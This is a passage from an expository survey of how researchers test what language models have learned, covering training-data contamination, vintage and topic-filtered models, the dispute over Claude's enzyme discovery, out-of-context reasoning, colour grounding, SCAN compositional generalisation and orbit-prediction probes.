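In a more realistic trial, they put four reworked versions of each MuSR question from one half into a set of 10,000 training examples. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained on clean data. The trial may overstate the problem. The rate of four in 10,000 came from the Python exercises, which resemble common code, whereas the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 also arose because the version trained on clean data got worse during training. Still, the MuSR results show why a question that is missing from the data in every wording can be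 a poor test of anything new, since the data may have included other questions from the same template.

### Training on older text

Researchers can train a model only on text published before a chosen date, instead of searching the training data for a concept. Such a model is called a vintage language model. This method excludes later paraphrases, translations and unnamed examples without anyone having to list them. However, it requires training a new model from scratch on much less text, a lot of which was scanned from paper and contains scanning errors.

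Later material usually gets into the training data through documents with the wrong date. For example, a library may list a Victorian novel under the year it was first published, even though the scanned copy has a modern introduction. Fine-tuning can also introduce later material if developers use examples written by a modern model to teach a model trained on old text how to answer questions. Leaks affected both talkie, a vintage language model, and a model trained on physics from before 1900. Researchers also need to choose the cutoff date carefully, as Misra's choice of 1915 for relativity shows.

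### Filtering out a topic

A filter removes one topic from a modern collection and leaves the rest in place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used one to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They flagged documents that contained at least two specialist terms from a list they had drawn up. The strictest version deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. A gentler version used a small program to review flagged documents in the last stage of training and put back the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation, but each version required training a new 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

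The filtered models did no better than guessing on one form of test about the removed topic, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in unrelated knowledge or common sense. The filtered models also withstood far more retraining on the topic than models that had learned it and then been trained to suppress it. This helps distinguish missing knowledge from knowledge that a model has but fails to show. However, the filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the context.

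The team also found that models can score well on a test without knowing the material. On the original multiple-choice questions, always picking the longest of four answers scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Training the filtered models on deliberately false documents about the topic also often raised their scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit hints in the answers.

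### The trouble with removing angular momentum

Removing a scientific concept is harder than removing a body of facts. A participant on the web forum LessWrong proposed deleting everything about angular momentum from a training set while keeping text and mathematics about momentum and rotation. Experimenters would then give the model some examples and time to think, and test whether it could answer questions about angular momentum. The participant guessed that this would be very expensive.

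Angular momentum measures how much an object is turning about a point. For an object with momentum **p** at position **r**, it is

$$\mathbf L=\mathbf r\times\mathbf p,$$

and it stays constant unless something applies a twisting force. A thorough filter would have to delete gyroscopes, tail rotors and spinning skaters, along with the physics code in many video games. It would have to remove the spin and orbits of electrons, and with them much of the explanation of the periodic table. Kepler's second law would have to go too. It says that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and the rate at which it does so is

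$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\frac{|\mathbf r\times\mathbf v|}{2}=\frac{|\mathbf L|}{2m},$$

where **v** is the planet's velocity and *m* its mass. An ordinary table of planetary positions therefore contains the evidence that angular momentum is conserved, even if nobody comments on it.

Even a corpus without any of this would determine the answer if it kept Newton's laws. The Sun's gravity **F** pulls a planet along the line between them, so

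$$\frac{d\mathbf L}{dt}=\mathbf v\times\mathbf p+\mathbf r\times\mathbf F=0,$$

because the vectors in each product lie along the same line. The experiment would therefore test whether a model can pick out a useful quantity that its data already determine. That seems to be what the participant wanted to know. Removing the information altogether would mean removing mechanics, and a model without mechanics would be in no position to answer the questions.

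### Inventing something new

A researcher can avoid searching for old material by inventing a language, a game or the physics of an imaginary world. This may take only a few hours, and it works on models whose training data are secret.

Invented concepts are often less original than they look. In one game, two players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to noughts and crosses on a magic square, a grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. Similarly, an invented language may be Turkish grammar with unfamiliar words. A published test can also enter the next model's training data. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend tests that keep producing new questions, but their own MuSR results suggest that the template needs to change as well.

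### The dispute over Claude's enzymes

People who argue about a real discovery can seldom run these tests. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) that Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Claude was searching for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked out 20. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed repeated pieces of DNA beside two genes, one for the enzyme and one for an unknown protein. Nobody yet knows what the system does. The Indian Express'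 *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so the claim of novelty concerns the repeats and the second protein.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, responded that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper with Claude. His group had also analysed the 2022 experiment that the agents later used as supporting evidence. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

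Mestre's drafts were in the context of his own conversations, and would have become training data only if Anthropic later trained on them. Anthropic denies doing so, and outsiders cannot check. The information could also have entered the training data in other ways. A company that Mestre advised filed a patent application in 2023 that included his enzymes, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times that many people in the field knew about the systems.

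Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he finds it more plausible that the scientists guided the search more than the company's description suggests. The scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and have not published their exact prompts. Four of the six people behind the work are senior molecular biologists, according to Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin.

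The agents could also have found the repeats in the database without any hint. In Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that records of the agents' work show Claude recognising the repeats as it read the DNA. They also identify signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This supports the claim that Claude can notice such a pattern once it is looking at the right stretch, but doesn't show that it found that stretch unguided. Mestre doubts that the agents could have found such rare systems so quickly. But 950 agents working for 21 hours did almost 20,000 hours of searching in total, which makes the speed less surprising.

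Several kinds of evidence would help to settle where the idea came from.

| Evidence | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The exact prompts, the five examples, and records of earlier or abandoned searches | How far the scientists directed the agents or chose among their results |
| Complete, timed records of the agents' work, including any web searches | Whether an agent remarked on the repeats after reading DNA or after reading somebody's description |
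| An outsider's search of all training data for Mestre's drafts, the patent application, and text derived from them | Whether the model could have learned of the system in training |
| Claude's answers about these viruses without the database or the web | A correct description of the repeats would point to the training data, while a failure would prove little |
| A new search with artificial repeats planted beside other enzymes | Whether the agents can spot such patterns where no one could have told them to look |
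| A new search by a model trained before Mestre first shared his work | Success would rule out his drafts as a necessary source |

Based on the public evidence, the DNA was enough to reveal the repeats, and no one has shown that the model was trained on Mestre's drafts. How much the prompts narrowed the search is unknown. Mestre may well have found the system first, but that would not show how Claude found it.

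### Questions to ask about a claim of absence

Someone who reads that "this was not in the training data" can ask:

1. Does "training data" include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and text from other models?
2. Who checked, and can an outsider repeat the check?
3. Did they look for translations, paraphrases, code and examples without the name?
4. If someone planted a reworded copy on purpose, would the method find it?
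5. Could a reader work the concept out from what remains?
6. What did the prompt and the tools supply, and who decided which result to report?
7. Could a model pass the test without the concept, for instance by choosing the longest answer or recognising a familiar puzzle?

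## Testing what a model infers from indirect evidence

The hotel's reviews together imply that it is next to a church, but a language model is trained on them one at a time, among millions of other texts. When someone later asks where the hotel is, none of the reviews is in the context. The model can answer only if it combined the clues during training, or stored them in a form it can combine as it answers.

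Researchers call this kind of inference out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the context. For example, a researcher might ask a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and tell it to answer immediately. Swift's birth year (1989) and that year's winner (Camilo José Cela) each appear in countless documents, but probably few people have had a reason to mention them together. Evans admits that it is often unclear whether a model reasoned or remembered. Experimenters can largely avoid this problem by making up the hidden fact.

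### Finding an unnamed city

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, wanted to know whether a model could piece together a dangerous fact from the hints left in its training data after the fact itself was removed. They gave Paris the code name "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of short documents, each giving the distance or compass direction between City 50337 and another place. None gave the city's real name.

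A few distances are enough to identify a city. Suppose City 50337 is 344 km from London, 878 km from Berlin and 1,053 km from Madrid. London and Berlin are 932 km apart. On a flat map with London at the origin and Berlin on the *x*-axis, the first two distances give

$$x=\frac{344^2+932^2-878^2}{2\times 932}\approx 116,\qquad y=\pm\sqrt{344^2-116^2}\approx\pm 324.$$

The city is therefore 116 km along the line from London to Berlin and 324 km to one side of it. The point on the southern side is Paris. The point on the northern side is in the North Sea off Yorkshire, about 1,600 km from Madrid, so the third distance rules it out.

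GPT-3.5 had a harder version of this problem. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so that no nearby city would reveal its location. They also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest 100 km. But they used 500 known cities for each hidden one, and errors like these mostly cancel out. If the known cities lay in all directions, someone with a map and all 500 distances could locate the hidden city to within about 10 km. The documents did not include the known cities' locations, so the model had to get those from its earlier training.

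The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, each with about 5,000 documents. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, then asked about the cities without including distances in the prompt or letting the models write out their reasoning. The models named the right city 56% of the time. When asked to pick a common local food from five dishes, with the wrong ones from neighbouring countries, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

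A model might answer "Paris" only because it often says "Paris". To check for this, the researchers measured how often the models gave each answer when asked about the other code names. The models gave the correct answer much more often than this baseline. Famous cities still had an advantage. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers then used only large, well-known cities, so the 56% is probably higher than it would be for an ordinary town.

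The models were also inconsistent, predicting distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 km but doing worse on cities closer than 2,000 km. A person who had worked out that City 50337 was Paris would find it easier to estimate the distance to London than to Sydney. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble producing distances shorter than any they had seen in fine-tuning.

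### Coins, functions and switches

The team tried four other kinds of hidden fact. In one task, each document reported a single toss of one of four coins, two of them fair and two biased. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% reliability, takes roughly

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.28\left(\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}+\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}\right)}{0.8-0.7}\right)^2\approx 121$$

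tosses, where 1.28 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top tenth of a bell curve. (The team's own calculation gives 122.) The models therefore had to combine more than a hundred documents, each almost worthless alone.

When asked whether the bias was 70% or 80%, all the models preferred 80%, including those trained on the 70% coins. But the models trained on 80% coins preferred it more strongly. The researchers could use the strength of the preference to tell which coins a model had been trained on for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all 8 copies of GPT-4. The tosses had clearly affected even the models that answered wrongly, but a test that only marked answers right or wrong would have missed this.

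Another task used 19 arithmetic functions, such as adding 14, or dividing by 3 and rounding down. Each had a meaningless six-letter name, and the training documents showed what it did to particular numbers. The models saw each pair of input and output about 13 times, so they could have memorised the pairs. Yet GPT-3.5 could often define a function correctly in Python code. It could also work backwards from an output to the input, although it had only seen them in the other order. It did well with unusual functions such as *x* + 883, but struggled with some that both multiply and add. When it had to apply one function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.

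In the third task, the hidden information was the values of on-off variables. Suppose X1 + X2 is odd, X2 + X3 is even, and X1 + X2 + X3 is odd. The first and last facts mean that X3 is 0, so X2 is 0 and X1 is 1. From many documents containing facts like these, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. The team got similar results with Llama 3, an open model from Meta.

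In these tasks, the model can tell from a name such as "City 50337" that there is something to find out, and it can link the answer to that name. The last task had no names. The researchers chose two of five functions and showed GPT-3.5 three input-output pairs at a time, all from one of the two, without mentioning that there were functions. It learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When asked afterwards to pick out the two functions, it did poorly, though better than the baseline.

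### The same evidence in the prompt

The team also put the training documents into the prompt to test whether GPT-3.5 could draw the same conclusions from reading them. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks, and no better than the baselines on the cities, coins and on-off variables. The comparison favours fine-tuning, because the prompts held at most 200 documents and fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant ones. But 200 coin tosses should be enough to tell the two biases apart, so a shortage of evidence does not fully explain the gap.

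The researchers also did not let the models write out any reasoning. Today's leading models normally reason at length before they answer, and could easily count the heads in a list of 200 tosses. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a current model can infer from a prompt, but it is more useful as evidence about the fine-tuned models. They probably did not recall the documents and work out the answer when asked, since GPT-3.5 could not do so even with the documents in its prompt, so most of the inference must have happened during training.

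GPT-4 gave better answers than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team gave both models. (One sentence in an appendix reverses this result.) On three of the four, GPT-4 was no better at predicting new examples like those in the training data, so a closer fit to the data cannot explain its better answers there. The team did not know how the two models differed in design and could not say whether size was the reason.

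### Inference, or a new name for an old idea

A sceptic can explain these results without any inference. GPT-3.5 could talk about Paris, its country and its food before the experiment began. Each distance document strengthens the connection between "City 50337" and whatever inside the model represents Paris, because that connection improves the model's predictions. After thousands of small training updates, the code name works like the word "Paris", and the model can answer questions about it using what it already knew about the city. The same explanation applies to *x* + 883, since a model that has never seen this exact function can still discuss it when someone writes it in a prompt.

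When readers raised this objection, the team granted that it might explain the results, but replied that models learn to predict the training data much more reliably than they learn to answer questions about the hidden fact. The task without names is a good example. One of the researchers later checked the arithmetic functions and found a correlation of only about 0.16 between predicting a function's outputs on numbers outside the training range and writing its definition. One model trained on 1.75*x* predicted most of the new outputs correctly but defined the function as 2*x*, 2.8*x* or 3.5*x*. Good predictions therefore don't automatically lead to correct verbal answers, though a new connection alone could still explain the answers that are correct.

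In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They repeated the city and function tasks, along with one in which training on cautious or risky choices leads a model to describe itself as cautious or risky. Inside a model, each token is represented by a long list of numbers, which every layer changes. When the team fine-tuned a single layer, the resulting changes to these numbers pointed along almost the same line everywhere, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In principle, fine-tuning could have changed the numbers differently for every text.

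Wang and colleagues then left the model unchanged and trained one fixed list of numbers, which they added to the model's internal activations wherever a code name appeared. This worked at least as well as fine-tuning. They tentatively suggest that the model already represents the concept and that training finds a direction that activates it. This explanation is very close to the sceptic's account.

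Some of Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation less neatly. The added numbers were usually very unlike the difference between the model's representations of "City 12345" and "London", which they should resemble if they simply turned one into the other. Repeated training runs on the same function also produced quite different lists of numbers. And when the researchers fine-tuned all the layers instead of one, Gemma almost completely failed the questions about cities and functions, probably because it memorised the training data. The evidence and the model were the same, so a failure in such a test may only mean that the researchers trained the wrong part of the network.

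In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues use a similar restriction to test simple logic. They train a model on statements such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, changing only the numbers that represent the new symbols, and then test it on *a* < *c*. Any ability to link the two statements must come from the rest of the network, which the training does not change.

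The city task does not test whether a model can learn a new concept. On the sceptic's account, the models lacked only the fact of which known city the code name stood for. Whether they can infer that fact is still useful to know, but a model that can identify Paris from distances may be unable to form a concept that it had no way to express beforehand, and these experiments do not test whether it can.

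### Recognising a chatbot from its description

Abduction is reasoning from general knowledge to the best explanation of an observation. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested this with three imaginary chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, but no examples of its replies. They then put sample replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

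GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time when it had seen no replies, and at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies. It did not recognise the other two chatbots, and vowel-heavy replies made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini recognised none of the three. One success in six cases, with the name that GPT-4o already favoured, is weak evidence of a general ability.

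In a second experiment, the team trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. The version that had learned the descriptions reached 50% after four rounds, while an ordinary GPT-4o needed all seven. The version with the descriptions also called itself Axolotl more often at first, but less often from the third round on, and by the sixth round less often than before the training began. The researchers suggest that it may have been forgetting the descriptions. The descriptions seem to have helped the model learn the behaviour, but it is less clear whether they did so by helping it work out which chatbot it was supposed to be.

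### Facts a model can recite but not build on

Models can build on some facts much more easily than others. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied this difference in eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters (the largest was Qwen3.8-27B). They took facts that the models might already know, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned the models on sentences about a novel in which the emblem of Italy shows a crab, without mentioning continents, and asked about places they had left out. A model that has learned the pattern will answer that Munich's emblem also shows a crab.

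Every model learned the labels in its training data perfectly, but success on the new places varied greatly across the 70 kinds of fact. To find out why, Mehri and Schütze tested whether they could read off each place's continent from a weighted sum of the numbers representing that place inside the original model. The better this worked before fine-tuning, the better the model did on new places afterwards, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in all eleven models. Whether the model could state the original fact predicted success less well, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74.

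The models' mistakes supported the same conclusion. When a model made a mistake, such as giving Munich a zebra as if the city were in Asia, the weighted sum more often ranked the wrong continent highly than the original model did. These findings are correlations, since the researchers did not change how a model represents a fact to see whether its inferences improved. They also did not test any leading commercial system. But the results suggest that quizzing a model on the relevant facts is a poor way to find out whether it can infer anything from them.

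### Colour without sight

A model trained only on text has only written descriptions of colour to learn from, detailed as they are, much as people have for infrared. Researchers have asked whether such a model gets the relations between colours right, and whether it can apply colour words correctly in new cases. Neither question is about whether it experiences colour. Most of the models in these studies are old, partly because many newer ones also train on images.

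In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether text-only models such as BERT capture how colours relate to one another. They compared the distances between colour words inside the models with distances on a standard colour map, where colours that look more different to people are farther apart. The two sets of distances matched to a significant degree, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. People evidently write about similar colours in similar ways, and the models learn this pattern.

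Knowing how colours relate to each other is not enough to tell which is which, because orange would still lie between red and yellow if someone rotated the whole colour wheel. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, therefore gave models a few fixed points. In the prompt, they paired some colour names with codes for the amounts of red, green and blue light to mix, then asked the models to name the colours of other codes. The largest version of GPT-3 could name some colours that were not among the examples, much as Hume's man fills in the missing shade of blue, while smaller models struggled.

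GPT-3 might have memorised the colour codes, since they are common on web pages. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick also tested rotated codes, which preserve the relations between the colours, and scrambled codes, which destroy them. Memorisation would not help with either, so better performance on rotated codes than on scrambled ones suggests that a model is using the relations. The design also suits other sensory concepts, because it separates what a model learned from text and the few examples that connect it to the world.

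Text seems to convey some parts of a concept better than others. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The models agreed with people most on qualities such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is. They agreed less on how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each sense, and least on how much people use parts of the body, such as the hands or feet, to interact with it. Models also trained on images were closer to people on ratings related to vision. Those models also differ from the text-only ones in other ways, but a gain related to vision is what one would expect if the images were responsible.

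### Blind and colourblind people

Comparisons with people can show how much of a concept depends on the senses. Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical or Embodied?*, asked colour-seeing adults, colourblind adults, painters and OpenAI's GPT to match colours with words and to interpret colour metaphors. The colourblind and colour-seeing adults gave very similar answers. GPT's associations were consistent across attempts but differed considerably from both groups'. It often failed to give coherent answers when asked to reverse its associations or explain an unfamiliar metaphor. Painters were the most likely to explain new metaphors through their experience of colour.

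People born blind are a better comparison than the colourblind adults, because most colourblind people see many colours and only confuse some of them. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) compares people born blind with sighted people. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars are. They also made similar judgements about invented objects and gave similar reasons.

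The blind participants were less sure of particular facts, but had a working idea of why things have the colours they do. Mehri and Schütze found almost the reverse in language models, which could often recite facts that they could not reason from. If having a concept means being able to predict and explain new cases, the blind participants have the concept of colour, and they must have learned much of it through language. A text-only model could plausibly learn it too, although people born blind also have bodies, other senses and others they can ask.

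None of these tests can measure experience. The blind participants reason well about colour without ever having seen it, so a model could give the same answers without having seen anything. Wrong answers would not show that a model lacks experience either, since a sighted person can be very bad at explaining metaphors.

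## Testing whether a model has learned the rule or only the cases

Suppose a network has practised adding numbers of up to four digits. It may have learned to carry, or it may have picked up thousands of small regularities that usually give the right total. New sums of the same kind will not show which it has learned, because they closely resemble the sums it practised on. A researcher can learn more by keeping certain sums out of training and testing the network on those. They might be six-digit sums, or all the sums in which a 7 and an 8 are added in the same column, so that the network has seen both digits but never added them together. The researcher can also change the rule by asking for sums in base 8.

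The ordinary new sums are still a useful comparison. A network that gets 60% of them right, and 55% of the six-digit ones, is bad at addition in general. One that gets 99% and 2% has learned something that works very well for numbers of the lengths it was trained on, but almost never for six-digit numbers.

### A language of thirteen words

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested networks this way with a tiny invented language, SCAN. Its 13 words make 20,910 commands, and each command translates into a sequence of actions. Take "jump opposite left after walk around left". The word "after" means that the second half comes first. "Walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times over. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping. The translation is therefore

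LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP.

Anyone who knows what each word does can translate a command they have never seen. Lake and Baroni trained 180 designs of recurrent network, the type that dominated machine translation before transformers. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best design translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. Another design, almost as good, translated about 93% correctly after training on only 4% of the commands.

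The researchers then trained the networks on every command that needs up to 22 actions, and tested them on those that need 24 to 48. The best design got 20.8% right. Some of the errors came from stopping at the wrong point, because the same design reached 60.2% when they forced it to produce the right number of actions.

In the most famous test, Lake and Baroni trained networks to translate commands into actions. The training data included "jump" only by itself, along with the full range of commands for walking, running and looking. The best network design got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. When they held out combinations with "turn left" instead, the best design got 90.3% right. They explain the difference by noting that the action LTURN occurs in the translations of many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had examples of it combined with other actions, whereas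 JUMP occurred only by itself. Even a network that did well with "turn left" made strange mistakes, such as getting "jump right and turn left" wrong while translating "jump right and turn left twice" correctly.

The "jump" test is somewhat unfair because nothing in the training data indicates that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". A person would assume so only because they know English. Lake and Baroni recognised this and added a few combined "jump" commands to the training data. With 8 of them, the best design got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A learner with a general rule for "twice" should hardly need 32 examples, so the fairer test still suggests the networks were learning case by case. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

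### What later methods changed

Researchers first tried better tests and better networks. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Lake and Baroni's group ran a follow-up in which they held out only new arrangements of familiar words from training, such as "jump around right". Recurrent networks still did not learn to combine the words by rule. Convolutional networks, which process a sequence in overlapping stretches, did better but made erratic mistakes. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network with separate parts for how words combine and what they mean, which did substantially better than other recurrent networks. But its designers had built in the distinction that the test was meant to detect.

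Changing the training helped more. In *Nature* in 2023, Lake and Baroni described a transformer trained on many small translation tasks in which the words kept changing their meanings. Because memorising those meanings was useless, the training favoured combining words by rule. The network then translated new "jump" commands almost perfectly, but it still failed when the answer was longer than any in its training.

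In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou and colleagues (2022) gave one of OpenAI's large models 14 worked examples that showed how to split a command into shorter ones and build up the answer. The model got at least 99% right on every version of SCAN, including the length test, where it got only 16% with ordinary step-by-step examples. It could evidently follow a rule well past the lengths it had been shown, but people had supplied the method of splitting commands. SCAN had also been public for years by then, so it may well have been in the training data.

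### Combinations that an ordinary prompt does not reveal

A model may fail a test because the prompt does not elicit an ability it has. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a clear example with small image generators. The training pictures showed large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but no small blue ones. The researchers asked for a small blue circle at many points during training.

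For a while, the ordinary prompt for a small blue circle produced the wrong picture. But when the researchers pushed the numbers that represent the prompt inside the network further in the direction of the missing property, the same network drew the circle correctly. The ordinary prompt began to work only after more training. The network could therefore combine "small" and "blue" before ordinary prompting revealed it.

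This makes a single failed prompt poor evidence that a model can't combine two concepts. But the method is hard to use in general. Park and colleagues knew that size and colour were the relevant properties, because they had made the pictures, and they knew which direction to push. Nobody knows this for everything a large model represents. The experiment also tested only a new pairing of two properties, each of which the network had seen many times.

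### Written reasoning on unfamiliar problems

Before answering, leading models write out steps, called a chain of thought, that often look as if the model is applying a rule. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues ask whether models are applying rules or producing text that resembles the worked solutions in their training data. They trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment they built, DataAlchemy, so they knew exactly what data each model had been trained on.

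Zhao and colleagues changed the task, length and format of the problems. For example, a model might have learned to shift each letter of a four-letter string along the alphabet, so that ABCD becomes BCDE. A new task would combine the shift with another operation in a way the model has not practised. A new length would be five letters, and a new format would word the same problem differently. The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning works when a problem resembles the training data and becomes "a brittle mirage" when it does not.

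Whether this carries over to large models is doubtful. A model trained only on four-letter puzzles has had no reason to treat their length as incidental. A large model has been trained on text about puzzles of many lengths and wordings, and may have learned that these seldom change the rule. Large models might therefore pass tests that small ones fail, even if both learn in the same way. Small models are still useful test subjects because researchers can be more certain of what they were trained on than they can with commercial models. The objection has to be tested on large models, using problems that are unfamiliar to them too.

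### A network that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler worked out in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

$$F=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The same law explains tides and falling apples. A network that predicts orbits might be using something like Kepler's ellipses, something like Newton's force, or neither.

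In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions were extremely accurate on new systems similar to those in its training data. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a guess that the planet stays where it is. At 100 steps, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

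They then tested what the network had learned with a method they call an inductive bias probe. They give the network a few examples of something new and examine how it generalises, because the way a learner fills gaps shows its assumptions.

1. The researchers list the quantities that matter in Newton's theory, which are the planet's position and velocity relative to the star, and the two masses. Together these make up the "state".
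2. They invent 100 different scores. Each is a weighted sum of the quantities in the state, so one score might depend mostly on the planet's speed and another on its position.
3. For each score, they take 100 examples of orbits and fine-tune a separate copy of the network to predict the score. The copy receives the orbits and the scores, but not the states.
4. They have all 100 copies score the same new orbits, and measure how similarly the copies treat each pair.
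5. They repeat the exercise with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the state itself, and compare the two.

If the *k*-th copy gives two points on orbits, *x* and *y*, the scores *m*ₖ(*x*) and *m*ₖ(*y*), their similarity is

$$I(x,y)=-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100}\bigl(m_k(x)-m_k(y)\bigr)^2.$$

The measure is zero when every copy gives both points the same score, and falls as the scores move apart. The probe checks whether the network treats two points alike whenever the oracle does. It does not mark any score as right or wrong, because several functions can fit the same few examples. The orbit network often failed this check, giving similar scores to orbits in very different states and different scores to orbits in nearly the same state.

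A network can score low on this probe and still have learned things that help with a new task. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the pieces. Their transformer almost always proposed legal moves, yet it scored no better on the probe than an untrained network of the same design, and was worse at telling different boards apart. But when they trained both networks to predict which player had more pieces, the one already trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy and the other 75.4%. When the researchers trained a different type of network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves correct, because predicting moves had not required it to track the other details of the board.

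### Asking the network for the force

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether the orbit network had learned Newton's law. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples, and it did poorly on the rest. They then trained it to predict the size of the force in thousands of other systems, and analysed its predictions with symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers.

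The program found a different formula in each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not involve distance at all. When the researchers gave the program predictions from a simple learner that had the true states, it recovered Newton's law all five times. The differing formulas show that the network's predictions did not consistently follow Newton's law or any other simple law. They are not evidence that the network has its own theory of gravity, because symbolic regression returns its best formula for any numbers, however messy.

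There is a complication with the masses. Newton's law of motion says that the force on a planet equals its mass times its acceleration. For a planet of mass *m* and a much heavier star of mass *M*, this gives

$$ma=\frac{GMm}{r^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{GM}{r^2}.$$

The planet's mass cancels out, so a light planet and one a hundred times heavier follow practically the same orbit. The orbits in the training data therefore contain almost no information about a planet's mass. Because the force on a planet depends on its mass, no network could have worked out the force from the positions. The oracle, however, received the masses as part of the state.

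The missing masses make the main comparison with the oracle a little unfair, but they do not account for the failure. Vafa and colleagues largely addressed the problem. In the test on thousands of systems, they gave the network the force at two points of each orbit it had to complete. One point is enough in principle, because the masses stay the same along an orbit, so if the force is *F*₁ at distance *r*₁, it is *F*₁(*r*₁/*r*)² at any other distance *r*. They also tried a simpler version of the probe, with two bodies of similar mass and known scores at two points of each orbit, and the results were still poor.

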